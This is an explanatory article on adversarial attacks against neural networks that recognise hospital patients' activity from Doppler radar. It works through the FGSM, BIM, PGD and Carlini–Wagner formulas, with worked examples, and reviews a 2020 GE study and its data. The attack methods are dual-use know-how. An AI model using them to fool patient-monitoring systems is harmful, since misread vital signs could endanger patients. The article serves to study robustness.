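# Adversarial attacks on neural networks that recognise hospital patients' activity from Doppler radar

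## How a radar and a neural network recognise what a patient is doing

A motion radar sends out a radio wave and compares it with its reflection. When something in front of the antenna moves, the reflection has a slightly different frequency (the Doppler effect), and the radar turns the difference into a voltage that rises and falls with the movement. Above a hospital bed, the radar produces one pattern while a patient lies still and breathes, another while the patient turns over, and almost none when the room is empty. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a classifier that slides learned filters along its input, can learn to distinguish these patterns.

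Someone who knows the internals of a CNN can compute a small change to its input that makes its answer wrong, even though a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers first demonstrated this well-known weakness on images. Yang, Zhao and Yan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, demonstrated it on a network that recognises the activity of people in a hospital room from radar data. All three worked at GE Research, General Electric's laboratory in Niskayuna, New York, and used data from a sensor that their colleagues had been developing for several years.

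### Why hospitals want contactless monitoring

The GE work was part of a pressure ulcer project funded by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A pressure ulcer is an injury to the skin and the tissue under it, usually over a bone, caused by pressure, alone or combined with shear. Immobile patients are at particular risk. *Multimodal Sensor System for Pressure Ulcer Wound Assessment and Care* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that US acute care facilities treat 2.5 million of these ulcers a year, at a cost of $11 billion. A sensor that detects movement could prompt a nurse to turn a patient who has not moved. Yang and colleagues put this use first.

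Another reason to use radar is to monitor vital signs. *A Clinically Evaluated Interferometric Continuous-Wave Radar System for the Contactless Measurement* cites retrospective analyses in which more than 70% of in-hospital deaths were unexpected, and argues that continuous monitoring may help to avoid some of them. The usual instruments for continuous monitoring must stay in contact with the skin. According to *A dataset of clinically recorded radar vital signs*, they restrict movement and set off false alarms when someone disturbs the electrodes, and staff grow tired of responding to frequent false alarms. *Contactless Breathing Monitoring at Home and in the Hospital* adds that attached sensors can irritate premature babies' skin and even cause pressure necrosis. Radar waves pass through clothing and mattresses, so the sensor doesn't have to touch the patient. In *Continuous In-Bed Monitoring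 of Vital Signs Using a Multi Radar Setup*, Schellenberger, Shi and colleagues (2020) put four radar modules under a mattress and sorted movements into getting into bed, getting out of it and moving about on it.

A camera could do much of this work, but patients may not want one in the room. *Radar-Based Contactless Monitoring in Different Inpatient Nursing Care Settings* (Ritter-Herschbach, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial of a commercial bed radar on two wards of a German university hospital. Nurses reported that many patients at first took the device for a camera and worried that it was filming them. The nurses liked being able to check breathing at night without waking anyone, but they made little use of the activity data, which they often considered less relevant than breathing and heart rate. Activity recognition may matter more in long-term care, where fewer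 staff are present to watch patients.

### The Doppler signal

Zhao, Ashe and colleagues (2016), in *Occupancy and Activity Monitoring with Doppler Sensing and Edge Analytics*, derive the signal from the two waves. The sensor transmits

s(t) = A₀ cos(2πf₀t + φ₀)

and receives

r(t) = A₁ cos(2πf₁t + φ₁),

where A is the magnitude of each wave, f its frequency and φ its phase (its position in the cycle at time zero). A circuit called a mixer multiplies them. By a standard trigonometric identity, the product of two cosines is half the sum of two others, one at the difference of the frequencies and one at their sum:

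m(t) = (A₀A₁/2) { cos[2π(f₁ − f₀)t + φ₁ − φ₀] + cos[2π(f₁ + f₀)t + φ₁ + φ₀] }

The GE sensor transmits at 5.8 GHz, so the sum term oscillates more than eleven billion times a second. A low-pass filter removes it and leaves the slow term:

d(t) = (A₀A₁/2) cos(2πΔf t + φ₁ − φ₀), with Δf = |f₁ − f₀|

This is the Doppler signal. If nothing moves, Δf is zero and d(t) stays constant.

At 5.8 GHz the wavelength is about 5.2 centimetres, and a body that approaches at speed v shifts the frequency by 2v divided by the wavelength. Someone who walks straight towards the antenna at one metre a second therefore produces an oscillation of about 39 cycles a second. The GE sensor takes ten readings a second, which can follow at most five cycles a second, so a walk shows up as irregular jumps and not as a clean wave. In breathing, the chest moves back and forth instead of travelling at a steady speed, so the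 phase of the returning wave also moves back and forth, and d(t) changes with it. A chest that rises by 5 millimetres shortens the wave's round trip by 10 millimetres, about a fifth of a wavelength, and the trip lengthens again as the chest falls.

In free space, the returning power also falls with the fourth power of distance, so a person twice as far away returns one sixteenth as much. Because Δf is an absolute difference, the sensor cannot tell whether a person is approaching or moving away. Zhao (2016), in *Robust Respiration Monitoring using Low-cost Doppler Sensor and Wireless Network*, found that one breath could appear as two when the chest moved one way and the abdomen the other. When a volunteer took 30 breaths in a two-minute test, the radar's estimate was off by more than five breaths a minute.

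### The GE sensor and its first test

In *Non-invasive Human Activity Monitoring using a Low-cost Doppler Sensor*, Zhao, Yu and Ashe (2015) modified a commercial home-security motion sensor so that it could pick up breathing. They fixed it to a ceiling rail above an adjustable bed in a mock hospital room of 5.5 by 7.5 metres. Two volunteers took part, and the team ran ten two-minute tests for each of four conditions: breathing in bed, turning in bed, walking in the room, and an empty bed and room.

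Because the sensor could not cover the whole room, the team also plugged two small radios into power outlets on the walls and measured how strongly each received the other's signal on 16 channels. A person walking around disturbs this signal even when far from the bed. The team calculated a few summary features from both sources, such as the mean and spread of the Doppler readings and their dominant frequency, and passed them to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws boundaries between groups of examples. They tested it by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on all the examples but one and then classifies the one left out.

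With the radio link, the classifier labelled 36 of the 40 tests correctly, or 90%. It mislabelled the other four, three breathing tests and one empty room, as turning. With the Doppler sensor alone, its accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 25% for guessing. Both figures come from two people, tested in one room. Since each person performed many of the tests, the classifier had nearly always trained on other recordings of the person it was classifying.

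By 2016 the GE team had a dual sensor, with one antenna facing the bed and the other facing the room. A sensor pointed down at the bed misses a person walking two metres away from it, while one facing sideways detects the walker but cannot distinguish breathing from the noise of an empty room. The stated purpose of this version was patient discharge. The hospital wanted to detect whether anyone was in a room, asleep or not, without installing a camera.

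### What the four classes contain

The later GE work on CNNs uses the same four conditions under slightly different names. A converter turns the sensor's voltage into whole numbers, and one unit of its output is called a count. The figures below come from the recordings Yang and colleagues used to test their network.

| Class | Lowest and highest reading (counts) | Standard deviation (counts) | Appearance |
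|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 1561 to 1641 | 4.8 | Small fluctuations around a constant level |
| Lying on bed | 1400 to 1964 | 42.6 | A regular wave from breathing |
| Turning on bed | 590 to 2469 | 166.4 | The largest swings |
| Walking in room | 1518 to 1647 | 12.6 | Irregular variation |

The readings vary less for a walking person than for a sleeping one, probably because the walker is farther from the sensor. The 2015 team saw strong variation when the walker passed close to the sensor and almost none when the walker was far away. Yang and colleagues describe a system with two antennas but give their network a single series of readings. The narrow range of the walking class suggests that this series came from the antenna above the bed.

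The recordings labelled "no vital signs" come from an empty room, although the name suggests a patient whose heart and breathing have stopped. Yang and colleagues warn that a network that mistook this class for "lying on bed" could endanger a life. By the Doppler equation, a motionless body should also give a nearly constant signal, so it may well produce a signal similar to that of an empty room. But nobody in these experiments recorded a patient in arrest or tested whether the network would put one in this class.

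Radar can also pick up movement in an empty room. Zhao, Tu and Chang (2019), in *Occupancy Sensing and Activity Recognition with Cameras and Wireless Sensors*, left the system running for two days and found a smooth, wave-like signal from the bed antenna when nobody was present. The plastic mattress, two metres below the antenna, was swelling and shrinking with the airflow from the heating and air conditioning. The signal stopped after six o'clock on Friday evening, when the building switched off the heating and air conditioning in that room.

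### Two descriptions of the data

Yang and colleagues cite the 2015 poster as the source of their recordings and mention "over forty trials". According to the 2019 paper that introduced the public dataset, the poster's 55% came from the same Doppler data, but the two inventories do not match.

| Condition | 2015 poster | 2019 dataset, as listed | 2019 dataset, recordings in the test half |
|---|---|---|---|
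| Lying or breathing in bed | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Turning in bed | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Walking in room | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Sitting in a chair | none | 10 | none |
| Empty room | 10 | Extra recordings before and after each trial | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 42, without the empty room | 21 |

The dataset's public record, also titled *Occupancy Sensing and Activity Recognition with Cameras and Wireless Sensors*, repeats the list of 42 trials, including sitting. For classification, the 2019 team replaced sitting with the empty room, citing a lack of data, although they list as many sitting trials as walking ones. They still report splitting 42 trials into two halves of 21. The simplest explanation is that ten empty-room recordings replaced the ten sitting trials, keeping the total at 42, but neither the paper nor the record confirms this. If the team recorded the empty room before and after each of the 42 trials,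 they had 84 such recordings to choose from, and they do not explain how they chose.

Other differences are harder to explain. The poster describes one Doppler sensor and ten recordings of breathing in bed, while the dataset has a dual sensor and twelve such recordings. The poster mentions two volunteers, but the 2019 paper and the public record mention "human subjects" without a number. The dataset may extend the 2015 tests, or it may be a separate collection from the same room. We therefore don't know how many people were recorded for the data used in the 2020 attack, and it could be as few as two. The support vector machine's 55% also can't be safely compared with any later CNN result, because the teams divided the data differently and may not have used the same data.

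### What the network does with a window of readings

A two-minute recording contains 1,200 readings. The CNN classifies a window of 256 consecutive readings at a time, or 25.6 seconds, which is long enough to hold several breaths. The window then moves along by one reading, so each recording yields 945 windows. The 21 test recordings alone provide 19,845 examples, but neighbouring windows are nearly identical.

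The network processes each window of readings with filters, which are short rows of numbers called weights. It lays a filter over the first few readings, multiplies each reading by the weight above it, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, for example, subtracts each reading from the one two places later, so its output is large where the signal climbs steeply. Another filter might give a large output at a peak or a sudden jump. Training sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and gradually adjusting them to reduce the errors on windows whose correct class is known.

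The network keeps the strongest outputs from each neighbourhood, applies more filters to them, and combines the results into four scores, one for each class. A last step turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the highest number is the network's answer, and people often call that number the network's confidence. A CNN works directly from the 256 readings, each of which can affect the result, whereas the 2015 classifier used features that engineers had picked.

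### Radars that produce images

Other groups use radars that also measure distance, and they give the network a picture. *Radar Signal Processing and Its Impact on Deep Learning-Driven Human Activity Recognition* (Ayaz, Alhumaily and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps, using University of Glasgow recordings of 81 volunteers. The radar sends a thousand short pulses a second, and each pulse sweeps upward in frequency. An echo from farther away lags further behind the outgoing sweep, so mixing the two produces a tone of higher frequency. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into the frequencies it contains, converts these tones into distances. The Glasgow radar can separate objects 37.5 centimetres apart.

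From there the processing can go several ways:

- Placing the distance profiles of successive pulses side by side gives a map of distance against time.
- A Fourier transform across a group of successive pulses, at each distance, gives the speeds found there. The result is a range–Doppler frame, an image of how much signal returns from each distance and speed at one moment.
- Fourier transforms of short, overlapping stretches of the signal give a micro-Doppler spectrogram, an image of how the speeds of the moving parts of a body change over time. When someone walks, the torso moves fairly steadily while the arms and legs swing, and each leaves its own trace.

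Some datasets supply the same recordings in all these forms, including *Continuous Human Activities Utilizing Three Pulsed Radars Exploiting Multipath*, which covers 14 people. The finished images are often small. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024), each spectrogram measures 128 by 128 points, which is still 16,384 numbers, compared with 256 in a GE window. The filters work as before, but they are small squares that slide in two directions. The format matters considerably to an attacker, because a spectrogram is computed in several steps, and changing one of its points is not the same as changing the radio wave.

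### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by a small, computed change, called a perturbation, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Random noise of the same size usually does little harm because its effects on the scores largely cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of each small change so that the effects add up. In one example from the 2020 paper, the network correctly classified a window of radar data from someone turning in bed, with a confidence of 0.99. After the perturbation, it classified the window as "lying on bed" with a confidence of 0.96, although the curves before and after the change looked much the same.

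How an attacker finds such a perturbation depends on what they know about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and can calculate exactly how a small change in each reading would shift the four scores. Yang and colleagues used only white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights. They can submit inputs and study the outputs, or train a substitute network on similar data and compute perturbations on it, hoping that these also work on the target, an effect known as transfer. An outsider is more likely to need a black-box attack, since a hospital or manufacturer has little reason to publish its network's weights.

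## How the perturbations are computed

### Why small changes are enough

To change a network's answer, an attacker has to shift its scores until a wrong class comes out on top. The arithmetic is simplest for a linear score, in which every reading has a fixed weight. For a window of n readings x₁, …, xₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ, the score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that s is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, and that the attacker may change each reading by at most ε, the bound. The most damaging choice is to lower every reading that has a positive weight by ε and raise every reading that has a negative weight by ε. Each term then falls by ε|wᵢ|, so the lead falls by

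ε Σ|wᵢ|

where Σ stands for the sum over all n readings. Now suppose that someone tosses a coin for each reading and adds or subtracts ε accordingly. The average effect on the lead is zero, and the typical effect (the standard deviation) is

ε √(Σwᵢ²)

If a window has 256 readings, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 1.7 counts, the computed change shifts the score by 1.7 × 256 × 0.01 = 4.35. The weights are invented for this example, but Yang and colleagues used a bound of 1.7 counts on radar data. Random noise that raises or lowers each reading by 1.7 counts, with equal probability, typically shifts the score by 1.7 × √(256 × 0.0001) = 0.27. The attack's shift is 16 times larger, and 16 is the square root of 256. The noise would do as much damage as the attack only if it happened to change all 256 readings in the right direction.

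A shift of 4.35 is large because a network turns scores into confidences by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the correct class's lead falls by 4.35, the odds in its favour fall by a factor of about 78. In a network choosing between two classes, 95% confidence in the right one would drop to 20%. Typical random noise working against the right class would reduce that confidence to about 94%.

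Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changing each of a linear model's n inputs by at most ε can move its score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε set to 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

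A computed change shifts the score at most √n times as far as random noise does, where n is the number of readings. This limit is 16 for 256 readings and 128 for a spectrogram of 128 by 128 points. It is reached only when all the weights are the same size. If only one reading had a nonzero weight, a computed change and a random one would shift the score equally far.

### How far the argument carries over to a CNN

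A CNN is not linear. The GE network sets negative filter outputs to zero and keeps only the strongest output in each neighbourhood. But both operations are linear in pieces, so as long as a perturbation leaves the same outputs at zero and the same ones strongest, each class score is a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant, and the calculation above is exact. A larger perturbation crosses into a neighbouring piece, where the weights are different.

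In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tracked the score of the wrong class along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. For the first 1,000 test images in each of two datasets, the score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the square-root rule to non-linear classifiers. They measured a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They proved that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, a change in a random direction must be roughly √n times as long as the shortest change that alters the classification. If an attacker can search for the best combination of m randomly chosen directions, the factor falls to about √(n/m), so an attacker restricted to a hundredth of the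 directions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest. On four image networks, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times this prediction.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. It found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. This is a fair objection to the strict version of the explanation, in which one linear piece covers the whole path between the two images. But a score can still rise fairly steadily across many pieces, as Carlini and Wagner's correlations suggest. For a radar CNN, the factor of 16 is best read as a rough guide to why computed changes have so much more effect than noise.

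### The rival account: fragile features

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the cause is in the data. A network learns any pattern that helps it predict the class, they argue, including patterns too faint for people to notice and small enough for an attacker to reverse.

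They define this for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature g is any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Writing E for the average over the data:

- g is useful if E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, meaning that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- g is robustly useful if E[min y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over every perturbation δ that the attacker may use.
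- g is useful but fragile ("non-robust", in their term) if it passes the first test but an attacker can wipe out or reverse its link with the label.

If the heating added a ripple of one count to the radar signal whenever the room was empty, a network could learn the ripple as a sign of an empty room, and it would be right on recordings from that room. An attacker limited to changes of at most 1.7 counts could erase the ripple or add it to the recording of a sleeping patient.

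To test whether real networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, until a network put it in a different, randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "ship". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% of them right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the classes.

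A little of the visible content might still have matched the new labels, so in a second version the team always moved a given class to the same wrong class. Anything the new network learned from the visible content would then point to the wrong answer, but it still got 43.7% right.

The fragile-features account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data will probably pick up similar faint patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to similar weights, which is much the same idea described in terms of the network rather than the data. Ilyas and colleagues supported the fragile-features account by showing that the types of network that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

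The account does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features should count as useful, and proposes judging them by whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

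Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest another cause. A network often stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can disturb one through another. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of overlap changed how easy the network was to fool. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which connects this with the fragile-features account, a network trained to resist attacks drops its fragile features, so it has fewer to store and they overlap less. Gorton and Lewis say there is still no consensus on the mechanism, and all these experiments used images or artificial data. The methods below work whatever the cause.

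### The gradient and the fast gradient sign method

The attacks start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For an input x whose correct class is y, the usual choice is

J(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

where θ stands for the network's weights, p(y | x) is its confidence in the correct class, and log is the natural logarithm. At a confidence of 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and at 0.04 it is 3.2.

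The gradient ∇ₓJ is a list of n numbers, one for each reading, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that reading increases. Backpropagation computes all of them in a single pass backwards through the network, from the loss to the input. Engineers use the same procedure to train the network, but the attacker uses it to adjust the data instead of the weights.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

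x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the adversarial example, and the sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every reading with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the rule from the linear example, with the gradient in place of the weights.

FGSM is quick because it needs only one gradient, but it relies on that gradient all the way to the edge of the bound, ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran it on 50,000 photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. Even the smallest bounds they tried halved the network's accuracy. Larger bounds made little further difference until ε reached 32, and accuracy came close to zero only at about 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

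### The basic iterative method, step by step

Kurakin and colleagues proposed taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from x′₀ = x and repeats

x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip{ x′ₖ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′ₖ, y)) }

where k counts the steps and α is the step size. Clip pulls any reading that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the bound. If zᵢ is reading i after a step, then

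Clip(zᵢ) = min{ xᵢ + ε, max{ xᵢ − ε, zᵢ } }

A made-up window of four readings shows how this works, with ε = 1.7 counts and α = 1 count.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1600 | 1603 | 1598 | 1601 |
| Gradient at the original | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| After step 1 | 1601 | 1602 | 1599 | 1600 |
| Gradient after step 1 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
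| After step 2, before clipping | 1602 | 1601 | 1598 | 1599 |
| After step 2, clipped | 1601.7 | 1601.3 | 1598 | 1599.3 |

In step 1, each reading moves one count in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. No reading has moved more than 1.7 counts, so clipping has no effect. In step 2, readings 1, 2 and 4 move another count in the same direction. They are now two counts from their original values, so clipping reduces that distance to 1.7.

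The gradient for reading 3, however, has changed sign, so raising the reading further would now help the network, and the second step returns it to 1598. FGSM would have used only the original gradient and raised the reading to 1599.7.

In their attacks on photographs, Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one unit per step and used 20 steps for a bound of 16 units. A pixel can reach the bound in 16 steps, which leaves four for changes of direction.

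### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a standard optimisation problem: find the perturbation δ, within an allowed set S, that makes the loss J(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats

x′ₖ₊₁ = Π( x′ₖ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′ₖ, y)) )

where Π (the projection) replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. If S contains every perturbation that changes no reading by more than ε, the projection is the same as BIM's clipping.

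The practical difference is that BIM starts at the original input, whereas Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the bound and run the attack many times. An attack that only ever increases the loss can get stuck at a low local maximum, where every small step reduces the loss. Starting from a different point gives the attack another chance to find a higher maximum.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point mattered by running projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each of two datasets. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they admit that their searches could have missed a perturbation with a much higher loss. A network that withstands PGD has therefore passed a demanding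 test, but a harmful perturbation could still exist within the bound.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and do as much damage as they can. Carlini and Wagner turned this around: they fix the wrong answer and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. In the version that measures size by Euclidean length, the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with every reading of x + δ between 0 and 1

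Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes, and c is a positive number that sets how much the wrong answer matters compared with the size of the change. The function f measures how far the network still is from giving the target class t:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the score of class i before the network turns scores into confidences. The inner maximum is the highest score among the classes other than the target. The number κ, zero or more, is the lead the attacker wants the target to have over that score.

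Suppose the scores are 5 for turning, 2 for lying, 1 for walking and 0 for no vital signs, and the attacker wants the network to output "lying". Then f is 5 − 2 = 3. f shrinks as the perturbation raises the score for lying and lowers the one for turning. If κ is zero, f reaches zero when the two scores are level and stays there, so the search can then improve the result only by making the perturbation smaller. With κ = 2, f would keep falling until the score for lying was 2 above the next highest.

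If c is too small, the optimisation leaves the input almost unchanged and never changes the network's answer. If it is too large, the answer changes at once, but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works, halving the range at each try. When they compared ways of setting up the problem, they made 20 tries per input, each with 10,000 optimisation steps, so the attack takes far longer than FGSM.

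To keep the readings between 0 and 1, they introduce a free variable vᵢ for each reading and set

δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, xᵢ + δᵢ lies between 0 and 1 whatever value the optimiser gives vᵢ.

This version does not limit how far any single reading can move. Moving all 256 readings by 1.7 counts gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 27.2, and so does moving only one reading by 27.2 counts. The single jump would be much easier to see on a plot of the signal.

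### Choosing the wrong answer

In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the class. The FGSM and BIM formulas above are untargeted: they add the gradient's sign because the attacker wants the loss for the correct class y to rise. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired class t and wants it to fall, so the plus becomes a minus:

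x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

The same two changes turn BIM into a targeted attack, which Kurakin and colleagues used to push photographs towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Both the class and the sign need to change, because subtracting the gradient for the correct class would increase the network's confidence in that class.

Carlini and Wagner's formula is for targeted attacks. For an untargeted attack, an attacker can run it for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation, or replace f with a function that reaches zero as soon as any wrong class scores as high as the correct one.

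Yang and colleagues worry most about a network reading "no vital signs" as "lying on bed", but they ran untargeted attacks, which may produce that mistake or another. The attacks' effect on accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker aiming for that error could cause it.

### From pictures to readings

All four methods were first described for images, and some details need adjusting for a time series. Kurakin and colleagues' clipping keeps each pixel within the perturbation bound and between 0 and 255. The second limit would reduce Doppler readings of around 1,600 counts to 255, so Yang and colleagues removed it and kept only the perturbation bound.

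The Carlini–Wagner attack has a similar problem, because it keeps every value between 0 and 1. Applied to raw counts, it would have to drag each reading down from about 1,600 to 1 or less. The usual solution is to rescale the data first:

u = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The test recordings range from 590 to 2,469 counts, so a change of 1.7 counts becomes about 0.0009 on a 0-to-1 scale. After computing the perturbation, the attacker converts the values back to counts. Yang and colleagues keep the 0-to-1 limit in their formula but do not mention rescaling. The IBM attack software they used may have done it automatically.

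The methods produce fractional values such as 1601.7, but the radar's converter outputs whole counts. If an attacker has to supply whole counts, a bound of 1.7 lets them change each reading by at most one. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with pixels. They rounded each value and, if the attack then failed, adjusted one pixel at a time until it worked again.

### The first attacks on time-series networks

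In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied FGSM and BIM, two attacks developed for images, to time series. They describe their work as the first on deep networks for time series. They cite only one earlier attack, by Izaskun Oregi and colleagues (2018), which used a single simulated dataset and fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier, a model that compares a new series with stored examples.

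The 2019 team trained a network called ResNet on each of the 85 datasets in a public archive, which range from engine noise to the electricity use of kettles. With ε = 0.1, in units they do not state, FGSM reduced its accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.9%. On a dataset where the network had to tell two kinds of coffee bean apart by the light they absorb, FGSM cut its accuracy from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing. On engine noise, accuracy under BIM fell almost to zero as ε grew, while FGSM became less effective at larger values of ε, probably because its single step overshot.

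Short series were harder to attack. The shortest in the archive had 24 readings, and in the example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plot, FGSM needed a bound of at least 0.3 to change the answer. They attribute this to the attacker having fewer readings to change. The linear argument implies the same, since with 24 readings a computed change can have at most 4.9 times the effect of random noise.

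The team also fed the perturbed series to a second type of network without recomputing the perturbations. The second network's accuracy dropped by 38.2% with the FGSM series and 42.8% with the BIM series, so the perturbations transferred well. However, both networks were trained on the same data, which an outsider attacking a hospital's system might not have.

A year later, Yang and colleagues applied FGSM and BIM to Doppler radar and added the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also allowed larger changes for some activities than for others.

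## The 2020 experiment on Doppler time series

Yang and colleagues presented their attack at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in July 2020. They attacked a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, in which every unit has a weight for every output of the previous step. Each convolutional layer is followed by pooling, which keeps only the strongest outputs. Based on the labels in the team's diagram, the pooling steps appear to shorten the series from 256 positions to 64 and then to 32. A laptop processor was enough to train the network.

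The GE team computed the perturbations with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free IBM software library that includes FGSM, BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0*, by Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), describes the version that the team cites. Nicolae and colleagues intended it mainly for image recognition and hoped to adapt it to time series in later releases.

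### 19,845 windows from 21 recordings

The 21 test recordings yield 945 windows each (1,200 − 256 + 1), or 19,845 in all. This number makes the results look more certain than they are, because two neighbouring windows share 255 of their 256 readings and the network will usually classify both correctly or both wrongly. If all 19,845 windows were independent, the network's 92.2% accuracy without an attack would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. But each recording has room for only four windows that don't overlap, or 84 in all, and 84 independent windows would give a margin of about 6 points.

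Even windows that don't overlap may be alike, because they come from the same person in the same position. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of windows, m the number per recording, and ρ the correlation between the results for two windows from the same recording. With ρ = 0.1, the 19,845 windows are worth about 208 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth 42, and the margin of error grows to about 8 points.

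The 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which introduced the dataset, gives some idea of how strongly errors cluster. The accuracies for each class, calculated from its table of errors made without an attack, match those in the 2020 paper to two decimal places, so both papers almost certainly describe the same trained network.

| Actual class | Classified as empty | Classified as lying | Classified as turning | Classified as walking |
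|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room ("no vital signs") | 4,595 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Lying on bed | 0 | 5,288 | 266 | 116 |
| Turning on bed | 0 | 106 | 4,298 | 321 |
| Walking in room | 532 | 75 | 0 | 4,118 |

The team also classified each recording by a vote among its windows. This gave the right class for 20 of the 21 recordings, a case accuracy of 95.2%, but misclassified one walking recording as an empty room. For "empty" to win that vote, it must have received at least 436 of the recording's 945 windows, because no walking windows were classified as "turning" and only 75 as "lying". That recording therefore accounts for at least 72% of the 607 errors in the walking class. Even if the recordings are independent, 20 correct out of 21 is compatible with a true case accuracy from about 76% to 99.9%. They may not be independent, since as few as two people may have made them all.

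### Accuracy under attack

The table gives window accuracy, the share of individual windows that the network classified correctly. The last row is the unweighted average of the four classes.

| Class | No attack | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 97.25% | 39.17% | 11.28% | 14.98% |
| Lying on bed | 93.26% | 70.83% | 68.71% | 68.78% |
| Turning on bed | 90.96% | 69.59% | 55.98% | 41.82% |
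| Walking in room | 87.15% | 43.81% | 31.70% | 43.07% |
| Average | 92.2% | 55.9% | 41.9% | 42.2% |

In the abstract, Yang and colleagues write that BIM "can reduce classification accuracy by as much as 85%". This figure comes from one class, "no vital signs", where accuracy fell by 86 percentage points, from 97.25% to 11.28%. The average over the four classes fell by 50 points, and accuracy on "lying on bed" fell by 25. The system still classified about four windows in ten correctly, though someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that its overall accuracy had dropped to about 10%.

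That is still a large drop for changes that are hard to see on a plot. Random guessing among four classes gives 25% accuracy, so BIM left the network's accuracy on an empty room well below chance.

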